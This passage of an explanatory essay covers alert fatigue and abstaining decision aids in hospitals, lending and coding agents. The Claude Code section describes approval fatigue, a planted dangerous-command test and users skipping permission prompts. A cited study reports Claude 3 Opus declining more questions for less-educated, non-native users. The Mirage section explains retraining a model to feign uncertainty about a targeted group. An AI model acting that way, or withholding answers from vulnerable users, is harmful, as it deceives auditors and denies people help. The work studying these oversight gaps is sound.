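| One more type of illness per patient, on average | 51% lower (not quite statistically significant) |
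| 100 more visits a year | 1% higher (not statistically significant) |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher |

The number of visits made no clear difference, so being busy does not seem to explain the overrides. More reminders per visit and a higher share of repeats did predict lower acceptance. The last row conflicts with the overload explanation, since more drug alerts should also add to the burden. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured cause, such as patients who take many drugs.

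If each extra reminder per visit lowers acceptance by 30%, adding reminders reduces the number a clinician acts on. A clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit acts on 0.60 of them per visit on average. With four, acceptance would fall to 14%, and the clinician would act on 0.56. With five, the clinician would act on 0.49. This calculation assumes that the extra reminders cause the drop, but the study only compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have had different patients or habits.

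The researchers tested for desensitisation by following six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for people over 65. That decline probably had another cause, because patients who came in later in the season were more likely to have had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly and then declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

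Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, especially among clinicians who already received thousands of alerts a year. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence for overload is stronger but still indirect. Whether the cause is desensitisation or overload, repeats are a sensible place to start cutting, because once clinicians had overridden a drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats.

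A decision aid that abstains can create the same problem. If the mole-checking tool defers on a harmless birthmark at every yearly visit, the dermatologist has to clear it each time. Storing the dermatologist's answer would avoid most of this work, as long as the tool still defers if the birthmark changes.

### What happens when hospitals cut alerts

A hospital that cuts alerts can raise its acceptance rate without making patients safer. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, which means acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%. But if staff accept 70 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital then removes 500 that nobody ever accepted, acceptance also doubles, even if staff read the remaining alerts no more carefully. To find out whether patients are safer, researchers have to count dangerous orders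 or measure harm directly.

*The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched at different times, in random order, to a system that showed alerts only for drug interactions the researchers considered high-risk in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk drug combinations that staff gave fell by 12% after adjustment for differences between units and patients. The true reduction was probably between 5% and 18%.

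This is good evidence that a short list of alerts can protect patients, but the trial didn't isolate the effect of removing alerts. Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts beforehand, so the 12% figure combines the effect of removing weak alerts in those units with the effect of introducing strong ones in the other four. A German-language review, *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, adds that the change came with better monitoring of the remaining high-risk combinations and shorter stays in intensive care.

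A more recent trial tested how far hospitals can cut mobilisation alarms, which alert nurses when a patient at risk of falling gets out of a bed or chair. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, cite research in which 52% of these alarms were false and nurses who were not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to respond. The trial randomly assigned 18 wards in Melbourne either to reduce or to eliminate their use of the alarms, starting at different times.

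Managers and clinicians decided beforehand that the alarms would be worth their cost only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 bed days.

| Change | Estimated extra falls per 1,000 bed days | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce alarms | 0.22 | 2.00 |
| Eliminate alarms | 0.90 | 3.68 |

Reducing the alarms barely passed the test, and eliminating them failed because the data could not rule out a large increase in falls. Patients on wards that eliminated the alarms said alarms disturbed their sleep less often.

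The wards did not follow their instructions closely. Those in the "reduced" group met their target in 22 of 45 monthly checks, and those in the "eliminated" group in 29 of 45. If the alarms prevent falls, falls might have increased more with better compliance. The trial supports reducing the alarms but does not show whether hospitals can safely eliminate them.

The way a hospital cuts alerts matters as much as the number it cuts. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a time after the first. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) modelled the effect of muting on a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With muting, the tool could hardly distinguish patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't, scoring 0.53 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance. Patients who developed sepsis had often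 set off a false alarm earlier, and muting then hid the alerts that came when treatment was most urgent.

Muting alerts by time is therefore riskier than removing alerts whose reason no longer applies. Masud and colleagues suggest that between 52% and 70% of their hospital's drug-allergy alerts could be removed because the patient had already received the drug. The lower figure counts only alerts where the patient received it after staff had recorded the allergy. That figure is safer to use because an earlier dose may have caused the reaction. Nobody has yet tested this rule on patients.

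Well-targeted interruptive alerts can improve care. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) studied an alert about antibiotics for sinusitis that first ran silently and was then shown to clinicians. After clinicians began seeing it, the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Clinicians typically spent seven seconds on the alert. Supportive care, the comparison measure, rose only from 66% to 71%, which could be chance. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something else may also have changed, but the stability of supportive care makes a general improvement in treatment less likely.

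Most research on computerised alerts reports their effect on prescribing but not on patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 13 randomised trials and 56 other studies. Eight of the trials and 50 of the other studies found better prescribing, but 58 of the 69 reported no patient outcomes. The non-randomised studies were also more likely to find a benefit (89%, compared with 62% of the trials), which is a reason to be cautious about before-and-after studies.

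Hospitals may keep poor alerts because the administrators who run the software and the people who use it judge alerts by different standards. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events. Users judged alerts by whether they changed treatment, improved outcomes and were accepted. An alert that everyone overrides can therefore still meet the administrators' standard.

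### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

A system can label weak alerts as weak instead of removing them. A *likelihood alarm* has several levels, each with a different probability that the danger is real. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared such alarms with an ordinary one in a simulated chemical plant. While doing arithmetic for another task, 44 students decided whether to repair containers that an alarm had flagged. They could not inspect the containers, so the alarm was their only information.

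All three systems flagged 68 of 100 containers and detected faults equally well. They differed only in how they divided up the warnings.

| System | Signal | Chance of a real fault | Times shown | Average times acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm level | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
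| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

With graded alarms, people acted on every red signal and ignored most of the yellow ones. They made fewer wrong decisions with two alarm levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, as people did not miss significantly fewer faults. In the two-level system, about half of the flagged faults were behind yellow signals.

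Ignoring the yellow signals made sense in this experiment. A missed fault and a needless repair each lost two points, so a repair was worthwhile only when a fault was more likely than not. For the same reason, ignoring the ordinary alarm completely would have lost participants the fewest points. In a hospital, a missed danger usually does far more harm than a needless check, so treating yellow as "safe" could be a serious mistake.

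The extra levels may not have caused the improvement. Wiczorek and colleagues note that people with three levels acted on most red and amber signals and treated yellow like green. An ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might have produced the same result. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, an experiment with student pilots, found no benefit from a three-level alert over a two-level one.

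Graded alarms seem most useful when people can investigate the doubtful ones. In another laboratory study, *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey found that people performed best when they had a likelihood alarm and could also check alerts against the underlying data. A decision aid could similarly grade its deferrals. If the tool in the thousand-case example deferred 400 cases, it could mark the 100 on which it was nearly guessing, so the reviewer could spend more time on them. These experiments did not test graded deferrals, and a reviewer might neglect the other 300.

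### Permission prompts for coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, have recently produced a form of alert fatigue. Anthropic's agent Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. These prompts are more like deferrals than drug alerts are, because the agent stops and waits for a person without claiming that anything is wrong. Anthropic says in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that the prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

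Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. A high approval rate, like a high override rate, proves little by itself. If 1% of commands were dangerous and users rejected only those, they would still approve 99%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do not approve everything automatically. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and a rejection may only mean that they want something changed.

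Anthropic also measured attention directly in an experiment. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline within a single session resembles the one that Ancker and colleagues looked for over months with new reminders but did not find. Either tiredness or familiarity with the prompts could explain it.

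The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing most of the prompts with an automated check called auto mode. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

Many users had already found ways around the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands automatically. Hospital staff sometimes do the same. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) describes wards where staff disabled or avoided alarms after earlier experience with them had exhausted the nurses. If a system asks too often, the operator may therefore stop paying attention even to the few questions that matter.

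Auto mode still goes back to asking the user if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. It missed 116 of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Adding their reviews to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers saw these commands among many harmless ones, and the experiment did not measure how many they would have caught if the agent had rarely asked.

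## Measuring and setting how often a system abstains

Anthropic could count the dangerous commands its testers missed because it had planted the commands itself. The owner of a decision aid doesn't already have the right answers for the cases where the tool abstained, and has to collect them one by one.

### Auditing the withheld answers

To find out whether a tool abstains too often, its owner can:

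1. Have the tool answer every case internally, and store the answer and its confidence even when the operator sees only an abstention.
2. Follow the abstained cases until the right answer is known.
3. Compare the withheld answers with the fallback's decisions, separately for each level of confidence.
4. Add the cost of reviews and of waiting.
5. Lower the threshold wherever the withheld answers would have cost less than the fallback, then repeat the audit.

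Suppose the tool in the thousand-case example defers everything below 90% confidence, which sends 400 cases to the reviewer. The audit would find:

| Tool's confidence | Deferred cases | Errors in withheld answers | Reviewer's errors | Cost of reviews | Effect of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 300 | 60 | 75 | 15 | Loses 30 |
| 55% | 100 | 45 | 25 | 5 | Saves 15 |
| Both groups | 400 | 105 | 100 | 20 | Loses 15 |

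The tool deferred 300 cases for no gain. Moving the threshold to 70% lets the tool answer them and cuts the total harm from 150 to 120. The owner has to look at each level of confidence separately because the totals in the bottom row are misleading. Over all 400 cases, the reviewer made five fewer errors than the tool would have, so a manager who compared only those totals would conclude that the deferrals were working. If each deferral also caused a delay that did a fifth as much harm as an error, the tool should answer the other 100 cases too.

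This audit can identify cases the tool deferred needlessly, but not cases it answered and should have deferred. To find those, the owner also has to send the reviewer a random sample of the cases the tool answered.

In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) also compare withheld answers with human ones. They point out that researchers usually report only the change in overall accuracy, which equals the effect on the deferred cases multiplied by the share of cases deferred. In the example, deferring the hardest 100 cases raises accuracy on those cases by 20 points but overall accuracy by only 2.

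They tried the method on four real datasets. People were about 30 points more accurate than a hate-speech system on the 10% of online posts it deferred to them. With pictures of galaxies, people did worse than the model on the deferred cases when it deferred more than 30% of the pictures. When it deferred only 10% or 20%, the gain from using people was too small to distinguish from chance.

On yes-or-no questions, the clinic can skip much of the follow-up, because a case on which the tool and the reviewer agree counts the same for both. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on about 105 of the 300 middling cases, and only those need a biopsy or a later check. The tool is right on about 60 of them and the reviewer on 45. Allowing for chance, the tool's 15-case advantage could be anywhere from about −5 to 35. Counting the cost of reviews as another 15 errors raises the loss from deferring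 to between 10 and 50 errors, so deferring is worse across the whole range.

### Missing and altered outcomes

Often nobody learns the right answer. A lender must make a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it, and a clinic seldom biopsies a mole that the reviewer called harmless. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns against judging fairness only on the people a system accepted. It fills in the missing outcomes with predictions, but errors in them can distort the result.

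An audit has the same problem if the clinic takes biopsies only when the reviewer is worried, because the clinic will never discover the melanomas that the reviewer missed and the tool would have caught. The clinic can fix this by checking a random sample of the patients the reviewer sent home, perhaps with a second visit six months later.

The reviewer's decision can also change the outcome. Suppose a tool withholds a warning that a patient will deteriorate, the reviewer orders treatment anyway, and the patient recovers. Anyone scoring the tool from its log will then count a good warning as an error. Using an outcome that treatment can't change, such as a biopsy result instead of survival, helps. Where no such outcome exists, the owner can show reviewers the withheld answer in a randomly chosen half of the deferred cases and compare how the two groups of patients fare. This trial also captures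 any change in how people decide after an abstention, which comparing stored answers can't do.

If the owner didn't store the withheld answers or won't share them, Palomba and colleagues suggest comparing cases just above and just below the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the tool decides cases at 91% and the reviewer decides those at 89%. Those cases should be about equally hard, so a jump in accuracy at the threshold shows the effect of deferring. The method doesn't measure the effect for cases far from the threshold, such as those at 55%. It also needs a lot of data, and many of the estimates from the real datasets were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

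Estimating the quality of withheld answers is harder for an outsider who sees only the answers a tool gives. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* shows that this is impossible if the tool always abstains on the same kind of case, since it could be arbitrarily bad at those. It becomes possible if the tool answers a random share of every kind of case, and the paper argues that safety-critical uses may need a policy that enforces this. In the example, answering a random 5% of the deferred cases would mean about five answers at 55% accuracy. Each adds 0.15 more loss than a deferral, so the five together add less loss than one error. Palomba and colleagues nonetheless call random abstention impractical for systems that defer to people. An owner who can store the withheld answers does not need random abstention.

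Audits go out of date. If a new camera cuts the tool's accuracy on the middling cases from 80% to 65%, the expected loss is 0.35 for an answer and 0.30 for a deferral, so the tool should start deferring those cases again. Moving the threshold also changes the reviewer's work. A reviewer who gets 100 cases instead of 400 has more time for each, but all of them are hard. The owner should therefore record the date and model version with every case, and repeat the comparison on recent cases after any change.

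### Coverage by group

A single coverage figure can hide large differences between groups of people. If a tool answers 90% of cases from a majority of 800 patients and 40% from a minority of 200, its overall coverage is 80%, but patients in the minority are six times as likely to have to wait for a specialist.

Abstention can also widen gaps in accuracy between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models on five datasets in which a model can learn a misleading shortcut. In one, the task was to find fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube. Those patients matter most because they may not have been diagnosed yet.

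On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less or lost accuracy. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In the task of identifying hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

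Abstaining removes the answers with the lowest confidence, which improves a group's accuracy only if those answers are the wrong ones. A model that relies on the presence of a chest tube can be confidently wrong about patients without one. Abstaining then keeps those errors and may remove correct answers given with less confidence. Jones and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how confidence is distributed, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

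Training models to do well on the worst-off group, instead of on average, largely avoided the problem. When those models abstained more, accuracy improved for every group at a similar rate. This training requires the developer to know which group each training case belongs to.

Jones and colleagues left unequal coverage across groups to later research. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured it in three image models, using pictures of birds on land and water backgrounds. They set one confidence threshold for all groups, aiming for 80% coverage. When they measured confidence as the gap between a model's two highest scores, coverage of the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. Using only the highest score reduced the shortfall to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

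The same change worked badly on pictures of 60 kinds of objects in six settings. It reduced the shortfall by at most 4 points and raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. For one of the models, adding random noise to the confidence figures would have done as well. Noise evens out coverage because it makes the tool abstain more or less at random, rather than on the pictures it is most likely to get wrong.

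An owner should therefore report each group's coverage and error rate together, because either figure can mislead on its own. For example, a group's error rate may look low only because the tool declined most of its cases.

A system can abstain more often for some groups than for others without being unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether pupils will answer questions correctly and that abstain on about 20% of predictions. The models abstained at similar rates for every gender category (19–22%), but more often for pupils in years 9 to 11 (22–29%) than for those in years 5 to 8 (15–18%). The paper attributes the age difference to difficulty and does not consider it unfair. Auditing the withheld predictions for each age group would test that explanation.

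The benefit of deferral can differ between groups too. In Palomba's chest X-ray data, deferring 20% of cases raised accuracy on the deferred X-rays of male patients by about 26 percentage points. The gain for female patients was smaller and could have been due to chance. This doesn't prove that the benefit differs by sex, but a hospital with such results should collect more data on women before relying on the average.

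A tool could have equal coverage for men and women, and for old and young, and still decline most cases from older women. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that fairness checks seldom examine these smaller groups.

A chatbot's coverage can also depend on what it is told about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus declined almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less-educated, non-native speaker of English, and 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 declined fewer than 2% in both cases.

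Some of these replies were refusals on sensitive topics, but others cited uncertainty. In one, Claude said the question was outside the user's experience of life in a small village and that it "would not want to guess and possibly mislead you". The researchers note that Claude gave other users the right answer. The models are more than two years old and the biographies were partly caricatures, so the figures are weak evidence about current chatbots, though the test is easy to repeat.

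### Uncertainty as a pretext

An institution can also use uncertainty as a pretext for turning people away. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid a certain kind of applicant. Rejecting such applicants openly might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender labels them "uncertain" and puts them through a review so demanding that many give up. The paper shows that this is technically feasible.

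Their method, called Mirage, retrains a model so that it behaves normally except on a chosen group. For that group, the model learns to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers, with a little extra on the right one. Its target confidence is

ε + (1 − ε)/C

where C is the number of possible answers and ε is a small number that the institution picks. With two answers and ε = 0.2, the target is 60%. In one test, the group was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model was still right about 94% of the time on this group and 92% of the time overall, the same as before, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

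The tampering does leave a trace on a calibration plot, because it makes the model underconfident. Confidential Guardian, the proposed check, works like this:

1. An auditor supplies cases with known answers.
2. The institution runs its model on them.
3. The check groups the answers by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each group.
4. The model fails if any gap exceeds a published limit.

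The institution must also provide a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic proof that it ran the calculation correctly on the model it had committed to. The auditor learns nothing about the model except whether it passed.

The check needs enough cases from the targeted group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those cases from the auditor's data, the tampering became much harder to detect. The auditor also needs known outcomes, which a lender lacks for people it never lent to. A model can be underconfident by accident, so failing the check is a reason to investigate but does not prove bad faith. The proofs can also be slow. They took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model but an estimated 333 seconds for a model that judged age from faces, or almost four days for a thousand faces.

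A lender with a perfectly calibrated model would pass Confidential Guardian's calibration check, but it can still set an unreasonably high confidence threshold or send the people it defers to a queue where they have little hope of a decision. An audit of withheld answers could expose this abuse because it tracks what happens to people after the tool abstains, but it depends on the lender keeping honest records.

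### Between silence and a full answer

A decision support tool can withhold an uncertain prediction or show it with a warning. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare these approaches and argue that showing the prediction beside a yellow warning flag is easier to defend under Britain's Equality Act 2010. A rule that looks neutral can break the Act if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An abstention threshold may leave some groups with slower, unaided decisions more often than others. The institution would then have to explain why it could not recalibrate the model, set separate thresholds or use a flag.

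This is a legal argument, and Sargeant and colleagues say it is uncertain how flags affect the quality of decisions. They worry most about a lender who sees an uncertain prediction that an applicant will repay and refuses the loan anyway. They cite evidence that most overrides are no better than random or favour people who already have an advantage. Warnings may also have too little effect. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges see a computer's estimate of the risk of reoffending if it came with five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges more sceptical, because people tend to anchor on a score once they see it.

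Whether to show an uncertain answer depends on how often it is right. In the wildlife experiment, the break-even accuracy was about 63%. If the same threshold applied to the thousand-case example, the tool should show its answer on the 300 cases where it is right 80% of the time and withhold it on the 100 where it is right 55% of the time. The threshold may be quite different for doctors, but the audit provides the accuracy figures a hospital would need to run its own test.

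The mole-checking tool could show its best guess with a calibrated probability, such as "benign, 80% likely". In the city-photograph study, calibrated advice helped people most, which is direct experimental support for this design. But the loan specialists gained little from seeing a probability, so a number near the middle of the scale may need a clear recommendation beside it.

The system could also answer part of the question, for instance "not a wart, but either a harmless mole or melanoma". Short conformal lists like this usually help. But in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, after the researchers equalised hit rates across groups, people sometimes did worse with lists than with no help when judging cases from groups for which the model was weak. Another risk, from the hospital survey, is that people read a missing part as "no".

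The tool could instead name the fact that would settle the case: "Cannot tell from this photograph. Please retake it in daylight." This option has the least evidence behind it. The system that asks for twelve missing hours of glucose readings is only a proposal, and the chess players who did well with flags could rely on there being a good move to find. Asking looks promising when the missing fact is easy to get. Deferring one of the hardest cases carries a loss of 0.30. If a new photograph adds 0.05 to the loss but raises the tool's accuracy to 90%, the expected loss falls to 0.15. If the photograph settles nothing and the tool defers anyway, the loss rises to 0.35. So the tool should ask only when a new photograph has a good chance of helping, which an owner can check by recording what happened after earlier requests.

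### What the law rewards

Manufacturers have a legal reason to prefer abstention to error. The law firm Covington (2025) explains that EU countries must adopt new product liability rules by 9 December 2026. The rules, which now cover AI and other software, make manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if the manufacturers were not at fault.

A wrong "benign" result on file would be strong evidence for a patient who sues. A patient harmed by a nine-week wait would have to show that the tool's abstention was a defect and that it caused the harm, which would probably be harder. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) allows other claims under national law, such as those based on contract or fault, so the patient might sue the clinic instead. The clinic would then bear the cost of excessive abstention, even if the manufacturer had set the threshold.

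The EU's AI Act will require human oversight and other duties for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment has delayed these requirements for many systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among those systems and gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in medical devices.

British data protection law gives companies a reason to involve a person in automated decisions, even if that person does very little. Sargeant and colleagues explain that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies leave most decisions to software alone, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. These safeguards apply only when there is "no meaningful human involvement". A company might therefore avoid them by having an employee approve every prediction,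 and the law is not yet clear about how closely the employee must review them. Abstention only partly solves this, because the person who handles the uncertain cases may still approve the confident predictions without reading them.

To discourage superficial reviews, Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the model's uncertainty, whether the system withheld or flagged its prediction, and whether the reviewer agreed and why. The company would have the data it needs for the audit if it also stored the withheld answer, the outcome and the time each review took.

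British public bodies have a further duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The ruling did not depend on proof that the software was biased. By the same reasoning, a public hospital that buys a diagnostic tool without asking how often it abstains on different groups could be in breach before using it on any patient. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate, so an applicant who suspects that a lender's "uncertain" label is unfair has to bring a claim.
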